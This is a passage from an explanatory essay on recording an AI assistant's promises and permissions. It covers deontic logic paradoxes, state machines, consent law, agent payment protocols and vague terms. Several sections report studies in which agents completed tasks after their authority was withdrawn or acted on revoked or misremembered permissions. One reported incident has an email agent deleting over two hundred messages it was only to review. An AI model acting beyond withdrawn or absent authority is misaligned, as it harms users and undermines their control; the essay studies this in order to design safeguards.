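If the input is ¬b, the simplest version outputs b and t, which brings back the odd duty to do both. If the program also feeds each output back in, b produces ¬t and the contradiction returns. Makinson and van der Torre later added constraints that set aside norms whose output conflicts with the facts. This leaves only t, which is the right next step, but the output no longer includes the duty to book, so the ledger must record its violation separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this framework makes it hard to express more complex statements,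 such as "someone believes an act is obligatory".

**Answer set programming** is a style of programming in which rules determine which sets of facts are acceptable. Gupta and colleagues use it to turn each obligation into a constraint that rejects any world where the obligation isn't met. Their method gives this program for Dana's room:

```
-b :- not b, not -b.
:- b, not -t.
:- -b, not t.
-b.
```

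Here `-b` means the program has derived that there is no booking, while `not b` means only that it can't derive that there is one. The first line requires a booking unless the program has derived that there is none. The next two lines rule out results with both a booking and a notice, or with neither. The last line records that the booking failed. If the program allows the assistant either to send the notice or not, the only acceptable result is the one in which the assistant sends it.

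This is simple, and a planner could use it to choose the assistant's next step. But the constraints only check situations and don't produce new duties. If the assistant has definitely sent no notice either, the program finds no acceptable world, and it doesn't report an overdue notice unless the designer also wrote an exception for that failure. The first constraint stops applying once the booking has failed, so the program doesn't separately record the broken promise.

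The encoding also translates O(b → ¬t) and b → O¬t into the same constraint, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, although the paradox depends on the difference between the two formulas. They handle conflicting duties by letting either one cancel the other. In the case of Omar's room, the assistant would have to keep only one promise, and breaking the other would not count as a violation.

### Does a state machine escape the paradoxes?

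A ledger built from state machines seems to avoid these paradoxes. It stores only the entries people made and has no inheritance rule, so "book a room or delete the calendar" never appears in it. Chisholm's four statements cause no trouble either. The table shows three entries for Dana's room over a week in which the search fails on Wednesday.

| Entry | Agenda final | Search fails | Notice sent | Friday at ten |
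|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a quiet room | active | active | active | violated |
| Send a notice if the search fails | conditional | active | discharged | discharged |
| Send no failure notice once a room is booked | conditional | conditional | conditional | expired |

The failed search is an event that activates the duty to send the notice. The third entry takes effect only after a booking, and none is made, so it never forbids the notice. The machine also records the violation, information that several of the logical repairs lose. In other cases, such as the merchant's refund, the violation itself activates the fallback.

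The machine escapes the contradiction because it uses factual detachment and leaves out deontic detachment. Having a state called "violated" isn't enough on its own, because standard deontic logic can itself be defined in terms of violation. Alan Ross Anderson suggested in the 1950s that p is obligatory when its absence necessarily brings about a violation. With the usual assumptions, this definition yields all the theorems of standard deontic logic, including Ross's paradox.

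John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic (1988) comes closer to a state machine, because it describes acts as steps from one state to another and forbids those that lead to a violation. Albert Anglberger found a serious flaw in it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After a forbidden act, Meyer's system forbids every further act and every failure to act. Adding the rule that duties can't conflict implies that no possible act is forbidden. A ledger avoids this by recording each violation on its own entry, so the assistant's failure to book a room doesn't make the notice it sends afterwards a second violation.

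Neighborhood semantics for deontic logic works much like a ledger. Each world has a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, and Op is true only if p is on the list. The weakest form keeps only the rule that logically equivalent propositions have the same status. A program that compares entries by their wording would lack even that rule, and might treat "book room 4 for Dana" and "reserve room 4 for Dana" as different duties.

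So state machines escape the paradoxes when they store obligations, but the claim that they also escape them in use is much weaker, because people want answers that no single entry contains.

Suppose the building requires anyone who books a room to submit the number of guests with the booking. A person who has promised to book a room concludes at once that they need that number. This inference is called deontic detachment, and the machine leaves it out. If the entry for the guest number activates only when the room is booked, the assistant learns about the requirement too late to plan for it.

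**Combining duties.** The assistant has promised Dana a quiet room and, in a later message, a room with a projector. She wants one room with both. If the promises are recorded as two separate entries, the assistant could keep both by booking a quiet room and a noisy one with a projector. A program that combines the entries needs a way to determine that they concern the same room. It may also have to combine a duty with a limit, such as a rule against spending more than $100.

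**Finding conflicts.** To detect that promising room 4 to Dana conflicts with promising it to Omar at the same hour, the program needs a rule that one room can't hold two meetings at once, because the wording of the promises doesn't include that fact. It also has to check promises in groups larger than pairs. If the assistant has promised three people a room each at ten and only two rooms are free, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three.

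**Answering "May I?"** Suppose the assistant wants to book the last quiet room for itself to run a test call. No entry forbids this, but it would make the promise to Dana impossible to keep. To give a useful answer, the program has to check how the act would affect the other entries. It also needs a policy for acts that no entry covers. In standard deontic logic, everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so whatever nobody has forbidden is permitted. Real rules have gaps, and a designer may prefer that the program refuse or ask Dana in these cases.

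*Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) distinguishes ought-statements that are rules from those that are judgments about what to do. A program can store promises in a ledger as rules and compute a judgment whenever the assistant needs one. If the program never writes its judgments back as new entries, Ross's paradox loses most of its force, because "book a room or delete the calendar" is never recorded as an obligation that an act could discharge. The program still has to choose which inferences to allow in its answers, and every choice has some of the drawbacks described above.

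### How language models handle the same inferences

A designer might leave these inferences to a language model, which has no fixed logic and might share people's sense of which ones are absurd. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 640 short problems about obligation and permission. Each gave a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed. Some problems matched common sense, some contradicted it, and some used made-up words. The five models tested all dated from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

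The researchers marked answers by ordinary judgment where it differs from standard deontic logic. They marked a model correct for rejecting the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", although the logic accepts it. The table shows how often the models rejected such steps in 40 problems based on Ross's paradox.

| Model | No worked examples | With worked examples |
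|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| Phi-4 | 67.5% | 82.5% |

The large gains are weak evidence of understanding, because one of the worked examples was Ross's letter case, with the answer. The low scores without examples are also ambiguous, because a model that accepts these steps is following standard deontic logic correctly. Its answers count as errors only because they differ from people's intuitions.

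The free choice results are harder to interpret because the paper's discussion conflicts with its detailed figures. In the discussion, Ozeki and colleagues write that the models did well at inferring "You may travel to Japan" from "You may travel to Japan or France", but tended to accept the step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance", which the researchers marked as wrong. The figures show the opposite. GPT-4o has a perfect score on everyday examples of adding an "or" when the prompt contains no worked examples, yet the paper also prints one of these that it got wrong, about cake and cookies, so the columns for the two inferences have probably been swapped.

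If so, GPT-4o accepted 90% of the free choice inferences without worked examples, and rejected only 57% of the steps that added an "or". Someone who accepts both kinds of step can get from "may read the calendar" to "may delete the calendar". Each problem involved a single step, so the test doesn't show whether a model would combine the two.

GPT-4o also had trouble with the simple inference from obligation to permission. Without worked examples, it accepted only 57% of these inferences, but it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording partly explains this. Some problems expressed permission as "You can choose to", and it's reasonable to deny that someone who must take care of their health can choose whether to.

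In a newer test, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 103 problems, many of them from medical ethics. In one, a patient who is confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to give it. Each problem came with an explanation of why the conclusion followed. The model translated both into a formal logic, a theorem prover checked the proof, and the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

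Farjami and colleagues compared four logics. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, where the prover accepted explanations for 77.67% of the problems. Both models did poorly with ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in link between obligation and permission. The two dyadic logics, designed to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, led to more syntax errors.

The simplest deontic logic was therefore the easiest for these models to use, despite its paradoxes. But the test supplied the conclusions and measured whether the models could prove them. With the same logic, the prover would also accept a proof that an assistant with a duty to book Dana a room has a duty to either book one or delete her calendar.

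## Permission, consent and the power to release

Standard deontic logic counts an act as permitted whenever nothing forbids it, but people often mean more than that by "permission". If no rule mentions Dana's photo folder, the assistant can open it without breaking a rule, even though Dana hasn't agreed to it. In *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright called this weak permission and reserved "strong permission" for acts that an authority has considered and decided to allow.

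The difference between weak permission and consent matters when rules change. Suppose Dana's employer bans assistants from staff calendars. A weak permission to read them disappears, because it existed only while no rule forbade it. Dana's consent remains and conflicts with the ban, so someone has to decide which prevails. Dana also can't withdraw a weak permission, because she never gave it and the ledger has no entry for her to close.

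### Who can release a promise

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used the word "right" for several things. Dana has a claim to a room because the assistant has a duty to book her one. By consenting, she gives the assistant a privilege to read her calendar, meaning that it no longer has a duty to keep out. She also has powers to change what others owe her or may do, such as releasing the assistant from its duty or withdrawing her consent. Because Omar has no power over her claim, she has what Hohfeld called an immunity against him.

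Claims and powers usually belong to the same person, but not always. For example, a guardian may be able to settle a child's claim.

In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens argues that promises serve people's interest in having authority over what others do, as well as any interest in knowing what will happen. On this view, the creditor normally has the power to release because that power is part of what a promise gives them. The promise lets Dana decide whether the assistant must book a room, even if she no longer needs one. If the assistant notices that everyone has accepted a video link, it should ask her before closing the entry.

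Stephen Darwall starts from accountability instead. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) and later essays, he argues that a duty owed to a particular person gives that person standing to demand that it be met, complain if it is breached and waive it. Anyone may criticize an assistant for breaking its promise to Dana, but only Dana can release it from that promise.

Outranking Dana doesn't give her manager the power to release the assistant from its promise. The manager could tell Dana to release it, or have the company block it from booking rooms. The block would prevent the booking without ending Dana's claim, so the entry should give the block as the reason the promise failed, rather than read "released". Benefiting from a promise doesn't give someone the power to release the assistant either. If the assistant promises Dana that it will book Omar a taxi, Dana can call it off but Omar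 can't, although some legal systems also give such beneficiaries rights.

Dana can share her power to release the assistant from a promise. Hohfeld analyzed agency, in which one person acts for another, as a grant of powers. If she says "Omar can change anything about Friday's meeting", Omar can release the assistant from finding a room for it, but not from a promise about Monday. A policy can also give someone this power. If her workplace already lets the facilities manager cancel any room booking, her claim could be cancelled from the start. If the company adds that rule later, whether it applies to her claim depends on whether she had accepted the company's right to change the rules.

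Some policy languages, such as Rei, have explicit statements for delegating and revoking permissions. In a ledger, each release should include who gave it and what entitled them to give it. The program has to check that entitlement when the release arrives, because Dana may have revoked Omar's power to release the day before.

### A state machine for Dana's consent

The two-state permission for Dana's calendar left out the request and the purpose, which the table below adds. "Given" means Dana has said yes without a stated purpose, and "limited" means she has agreed to a particular purpose. The assistant may read the calendar only in the "limited" state.

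| State now | Assistant asks | Dana says yes in general | Dana agrees to a purpose | Dana refuses or withdraws | Time or purpose ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requested | requested | given | limited | withdrawn | expired |
| given | given | given | limited | withdrawn | expired |
| limited | limited | limited | limited | withdrawn | expired |
| withdrawn | requested | given | limited | withdrawn | withdrawn |
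| expired | requested | given | limited | withdrawn | expired |

Suppose the assistant asks for access to Dana's calendar on Monday and she replies "Sure". The entry moves to "given", and the assistant has to say what it wants the calendar for. She agrees that it may look for a free hour on Friday, and the entry becomes "limited". On Wednesday she withdraws her consent. If the assistant asks again on Thursday, the entry returns to "requested", but the assistant still has no access. If she never answers, the request expires, so her silence doesn't count as consent. A second purpose, such as planning her travel, needs its own entry.

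The machine records who asked, what Dana agreed to, and when she changed her mind. But it records the same event and enters the same state whether she says "Sure" because she has read the request carefully, because she is in a hurry, or because she thinks her manager expects it.

### The legal test for consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Under Article 7, the organization using the data must be able to show that the person consented. It must ask in clear and plain language, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if a service depends on it but doesn't need that use of the data, or if there is an imbalance of power. European regulators consider most employee consent doubtful because of that imbalance. If Dana's employer supplies the assistant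 and expects everyone to use it, her consent may be invalid even if her entry reads "limited".

A defender of ledgers can reply that courts can't see into Dana's mind either, so they rely on evidence, which a ledger can store. It could keep the exact request she saw, her reply, the time, the alternatives on offer and the steps needed to withdraw. It could also record what happened to colleagues who refused, which is some evidence of whether she was free to refuse. The law requires her to know at least who will use her data and why, but it doesn't require proof that she understood everything.

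This is a good reply, but the evidence has to come from the person who consented. In *Orange România* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice considered phone contracts stating that customers had agreed to let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The company's sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customers signed. The court held that such a contract doesn't prove valid consent. A ledger entry that the assistant writes about Dana's agreement has the same weakness unless it records what she herself did.

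### Withdrawal while a task is under way

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. The assistant did nothing wrong by reading Dana's calendar on Monday, but it must not rely on her consent to read it again on Thursday. It still owes her the room, so it should carry on with steps that don't need the calendar and tell her if it can't finish.

Many systems control access with a token, a digital pass that works until a set time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can remain valid after the task is complete, and that a call allowed as a task's first step may not be allowed as its fiftieth. Asking users for permission at every step also works poorly, because they get tired and start granting broad, lasting approval.

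*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the assistant queues a calendar search while Dana's permission is number 7. If she withdraws permission, the number becomes 8, and a check at the calendar rejects the queued search. If she grants access again, the number becomes 9 and the old search still fails, so the assistant has to request a new decision.

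*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested what agents do when their authority lapses partway through a task. The prompt allowed each change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. The agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority.

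| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the runs. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, since their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But in those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority 8 times and Gemma 13 times. The stronger models respected a withdrawal when someone told them about it, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for one. So when Dana withdraws consent, the ledger should notify every agent that relies on that consent.

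A notice can still arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice condition happened because it had already sent the change along with its preparation. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change, so that nobody can withdraw authority between the check and the change. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published software after a silent withdrawal in all 12 runs without such a check and in none of the 12 runs with it. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, they used a separately approved test site instead, as their instructions allowed.

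The check also has to confirm that a live approval covers the specific draft being sent. Suppose Dana approves the first draft of an invitation, then a second, and then withdraws the second approval. A program that separately confirms "there is a live approval" and "this is the latest draft" would send the second draft, even though the only live approval is for the first.

Immediate withdrawal is harder when different services hold the approval and the data. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a single-use pass that expires after a short time τ. If each service's clock is within ε of the correct time, the agent can use the pass for at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. With a five-second pass and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, a withdrawal might not take effect for up to 5.2 seconds.

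### Copies and memories

The assistant may have copied parts of Dana's calendar into a summary or a plan before she withdrew consent. Under the GDPR, she can have the data erased if the organization has no other legal ground for keeping it, and the organization must usually tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure. The ledger should therefore record where the assistant sent data as well as when it read the calendar. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a system has to check summaries and derived rules separately, because deleting the original record may not remove its influence.

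An agent's memory can also keep returning a permission after it has been revoked. Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five such systems a revoked workplace policy and its replacement, then had agents act on whatever the systems returned. One revoked policy let a single reviewer approve new software.

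Two setups returned the revoked policy every time, ranked above its replacement, and agents took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials. They never took it when a filter removed records marked as revoked. Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts only lowered the rate from 43.1% to 37.2%, because they couldn't see which facts were outdated. One of the two setups returned the revoked policy only because the researchers had switched off its built-in filter. But that filter works only if the revoked record has been marked. When the systems had to recognize a revocation in ordinary text, three of the five did not record it in any of nine scenarios.

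*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies memories that models write themselves. One model read an organization's messages and kept notes on who could do what, and another acted on the notes. In one example, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee, then limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing record later listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model keeping the notes treated that label as a new permission.

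The update method mattered more than the format. When models wrote structured records from the full history, agents carried out 0.8% of the unauthorized requests. When models updated the same kind of records one batch of messages at a time, the rate was 27.7%. Once the memory wrongly showed an action as allowed, agents took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the record, this happened once in 390 trials. Models also treated the agent's own activity log as evidence, creating 171 permission records based only on that log, compared with 4 in a control condition. So a language model that keeps rewriting a ledger can record the assistant's past reads as permission for new ones.

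In the design closest to a proper ledger, the model reported only what had changed, and ordinary code kept the current state. This reduced unauthorized actions from 23.4% to 9.3%, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 93.0% to 68.6%. The code worked as intended, but the model missed some grants, which blocked valid requests, and some withdrawals, which left old permissions in force. Letting people grant or withdraw permissions with a button would avoid much of this, since nobody would have to find them in a conversation.

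These cases were synthetic, but Cerruti and colleagues also cite a report of a real one. In February 2026, an email agent's software condensed the conversation and lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

Researchers have paid little attention to how permission is withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them while the agent is running.

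### Permission passed on to others

Suppose Dana lets the assistant read her calendar, and the assistant lets a scheduling program read it too. When she withdraws the assistant's permission, the program should normally lose access as well. But if she had also given the program permission directly, the program should keep its access. Before the withdrawal, a list of who can read the calendar would be the same in both cases.

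In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a record must keep to handle such cases. As with the depot's crates, two histories can share a state only if the correct responses to whatever happens later are the same for both. Suppose an owner gives access to the first of N agents, which gives it to the second, and so on. Anyone in the chain can also grant access directly to an agent further down, skipping those in between. None of the N(N − 1)/2 possible direct grants changes who has access now, but each may preserve an agent's access after others withdraw their grants. The record therefore has to distinguish at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) cases.

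With ten agents, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible combinations of direct grants, but a ledger needs only 45 yes-or-no entries, one for each possible grant. The ledger should therefore store who gave each permission to whom, and use those records to compute who has access.

A summary can lose this information. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of histories for which the correct answers after the same withdrawal were opposite. With the full history, it answered both correctly in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short extract that was identical for both histories, it never answered both correctly, and no model could have.

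### Records for agents that buy things

Several companies now propose standard records of what agents agree to. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large private alternative to the courts, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the company Integra Ledger on June 24, 2026. The protocol ties the terms of a deal to the agent's payment. Its pre-launch specification, *The Standard*, requires only a link to the seller's terms. The seller can also add a digital fingerprint of the document, ask for a signature, and name a method for resolving disputes.

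The Agentic Payment Protocol (AP2) records a user's permission for an agent to buy something. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to give that permission. The user can approve a specific purchase or sign an "open mandate" that sets limits. Under an open mandate, the agent later signs a "closed mandate" for a purchase within those limits, and the merchant's software checks the closed mandate against the open one. The user approves mandates on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model, which might misstate what the user is signing.

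| Record | What it can show | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Link to terms | Where the seller published its terms | Whether buying through an agent counts as accepting them |
| Fingerprint of terms | Which exact document applied | Whether anyone agreed to it |
| Signature and timestamp | That a particular key signed the document, and when | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
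| Identity attached to the key | Whose key it was | Whether that party was legally able to agree |
| Dispute method and jurisdiction | The procedure and law the terms name | Whether the choice is fair, and whether consumer law overrides it |
| AP2 open mandate | The limits the user approved, and which agent may act within them | Whether the user understood the limits |
| AP2 closed checkout mandate | The exact purchase the user or agent approved | Whether it was what the user wanted |
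| AP2 closed payment mandate | Approval to pay for that purchase | Who bears the loss if something goes wrong |
| AP2 receipts | That the merchant or payment processor accepted or rejected the mandate | Whether the goods arrived as promised |

PayPal claims more than this when it describes AP2's mandates as giving consumers "non-repudiable proof of intent". But if Dana approves "a projector under $300" and the assistant buys one that doesn't work with her laptop, every signature is valid and the purchase is within the limits, yet it isn't what she intended. AP2 also relies on the approval screen to obtain informed consent, so a valid signature doesn't show that she was informed.

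The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* is more careful, stating that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", only provable. The protocol's own documents are less consistent. *Level 1* treats going ahead with a purchase after finding the terms as consent, while *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority has settled whether such a purchase by an agent binds its user. The appendix also warns that a signature alone doesn't answer every question about an agent's authority.

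Much of that authority comes from a file the user's side keeps. Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* describes limits on what an agent may accept, such as a maximum price or a list of acceptable jurisdictions. In one sample policy, the agent may sign for less than $10,000 and a person must approve anything larger. In Hohfeld's terms, the policy defines the power the user has granted. Sellers usually can't see it, so a dispute may depend on whether the agent reasonably appeared to have authority that it lacked.

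Withdrawal is also awkward for signed records, because a signature stays valid after the signer changes their mind. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. That shortens the time in which an unwanted mandate can be used, but if Dana changes her mind before it expires, the merchant needs a current source that shows she has withdrawn it.

### Whose access is it?

If Dana's assistant shops with her account, it may need the shop's permission as well as hers. Amazon objected when the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a browser whose assistant can browse and buy from users' password-protected Amazon accounts. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court ordered a preliminary halt to this access in March 2026 because Amazon hadn't authorized it, even if its customers had.

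On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. It concluded that Perplexity didn't "access" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the main US anti-hacking law (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to the digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, the court reasoned that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

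This matters because the same court ruled in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. Whether a site can shut out an agent under this law therefore depends heavily on who is using the site, which can be debatable. For example, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Comet's assistant needs instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user.

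The ruling concerns a preliminary order under one law, so it doesn't settle whether a customer who sends an agent breaks a site's terms. A ledger should keep Dana's consent and the shop's permission as separate entries, since either party may withdraw without the other.

The state machine should also record whom the agent was acting for, because Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot, while the Ninth Circuit attributed the Comet assistant's shopping to the user.

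## Terms with no fixed boundary

Suppose Dana leaves her consent in place, nobody releases the assistant, and it books room 4 for Friday. The ledger still can't show whether the assistant has kept its promise until someone decides whether room 4 is quiet. The entry becomes "discharged" only when the promised result comes true, and a booking system can confirm that the room is booked but can't confirm that it is quiet.

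### How a word can be unclear

A term is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings. "Quiet room" is ambiguous because some offices use the name for a room where nobody may talk, which would be useless for a meeting, but Dana could clear this up in a few words. The word "quiet" is also vague, which means that it has one meaning without an exact boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", which clearly picks out one property, although no specific height makes someone tall.

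Open texture is harder to notice because it may never cause trouble. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in a 1945 paper, which *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes. Waismann imagines going next door to check whether there is a cat there, and seeing one. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species. The same doubt would arise about "gold" if a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation.

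Shapiro and Roberts define open texture as the possibility of a case that neither the established use of a term nor the facts can settle. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every doubt that could arise. Suppose Dana's building installs speakers that cancel noise around each chair. People sitting in the room hear almost nothing, but a microphone on the table picks up the traffic outside. People who learned the word "quiet" before such rooms existed never had to decide whether it applies to a room like this.

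*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, a paper on the origins of the concept, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what anyone can know. A ledger needs to keep them separate. If Dana and the assistant disagree about how much traffic noise reaches the table, a sound meter can settle it. If they agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the room is quiet, more data won't help, and someone has to decide whether it counts as quiet.

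Other terms are open because the parties want them to be. If the assistant promises "reasonable efforts" to find a quiet room, someone will have to judge later how much searching was enough. Lawyers call such a term a standard, as opposed to a rule such as "check all six rooms on the second floor". A programmer who replaces the standard with the rule changes the promise rather than clarifying it, because the parties chose to leave room for that judgment.

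### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, made a similar point about law with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge can't deduce the answer from the word and has to consider what the rule ought to cover. He later borrowed the term "open texture" for this feature of rules.

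The legal theorist Lon Fuller replied in the same journal with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, in which he imagined local patriots who want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so in ordinary talk it is a vehicle. But Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excludes it without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that this challenged the core of Hart's picture, not the penumbra.

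Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, though the rule was presumably aimed at people like the second.

Hart's article already contained part of an answer. According to Pomona College's course notes on the debate, he thought his opponents exaggerated how often the law is unclear, since doubt about some applications doesn't imply doubt about most. In 1983 he also accepted that a rule's agreed purpose can help to fix what its words cover. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that such resources still can't remove all the indeterminacy that vague words cause.

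Hart's point is more useful in most cases involving Dana's room. If builders are drilling next door, anyone can tell that the room isn't quiet without a theory of interpretation. But Fuller's point explains how a program can go wrong even when a case looks clear, since it may have no information about why she wanted quiet.

### Three tests and one interview

A programmer could give the machine a usable test for "quiet" in several ways, each of which changes the promise.

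| Test | What the assistant now owes Dana |
|---|---|
| Decibel limit | A room with average noise below 40 decibels |
| Approved list | A room that someone has previously judged to be quiet |
| Judge's verdict | A room that the office manager calls quiet |

Suppose Dana's meeting on Friday is a recorded interview in Room 4. The room averages 34 decibels and is on the approved list, and the office manager, who has held many meetings there, calls it quiet. By all three tests, the assistant has kept its promise. But a sales training session is taking place next door, and Dana can't use the recording because the voices, though faint, are clear enough for listeners to make out words.

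The tests can also reject a good room. Room 7 has a fan that hums steadily at 43 decibels, so it isn't on the list and the manager calls it noisy. Dana's editing software removes steady hums easily, so room 7 would have suited her better than room 4.

The programmer could add a test for speech coming through the walls, and should if Dana often records interviews. But that test covers only the kind of failure that has already happened, and the next one may have a cause nobody has thought of. Dana could have asked about voices if the assistant had offered her "a room below 40 decibels" at the start. If a program substitutes that limit afterwards, it changes the promise without her agreement.

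### When wording and purpose conflict

Psychologists and legal scholars have tested how people handle cases like Fuller's. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people stories about four rules, including one against vehicles in a park. Another rule banned dogs from a restaurant to prevent interruptions by unruly pets. In the stories about that rule, people violated its wording, its purpose, both or neither.

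| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a naughty monkey | No | Yes |
| A man meeting colleagues for dinner | No | No |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each person had broken the rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected their ratings.

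The balance between wording and purpose also depends on how long people take to answer. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues used for comparison, some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. The delay raised the effect of the wording from 0.48 to 0.66 and lowered the effect of the purpose from 0.39 to 0.24, where 1 would mean that the factor settled every answer. An office manager who answers Dana's question right away may therefore give a different verdict from one who thinks it over.

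Early language models stuck closely to the wording of rules. In one story from *When to Make Exceptions (2022)*, a camp bans jumping into the pool with a big splash, to protect artwork from the water. The art is already ruined when a child jumps in. 70% of human responses favored allowing the jump, but InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered that the child had broken the rule and acted wrongly.

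Later models respond to purpose too. Nunes and colleagues tested four 2024 models on stories written after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorized people's answers. Both wording and purpose affected the models' ratings. The researchers then tested four newer, smaller models, such as GPT-5 Mini, with different prompts and the rating scale reversed. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically 0.91 and never fell below 0.775.

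However, a model's answers varied less than people's. In the first test, people's ratings of the same story had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. The researchers had adjusted the models' settings to try to make them vary as much as people. Asking one model the same question many times is therefore a poor way to find out how much people would disagree.

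### Models as judges

Deciding whether something counts as "quiet" or "reasonable efforts" requires applying a standard. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. The judges decided which state's law should govern the damages after a car accident. Kansas law would limit the victim's damages for pain and similar losses to $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000.

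Some judges had to apply a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. The judges gave what the designers considered the correct answer 52% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it in all 200 runs.

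The judges seem to have disliked the limit on damages. Only 31% applied Kansas law, when 46% should have. The gap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, as one would expect if the standard gave them more room to do what they thought fair. Posner and Saran aren't certain that the standard always requires the law of the shared home state, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion. GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply a standard consistently once the standard has a fixed reading, but much weaker evidence about whether it would use discretion well.

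*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) had found a similar contrast with an older model. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, while sympathy influenced 31 federal judges.

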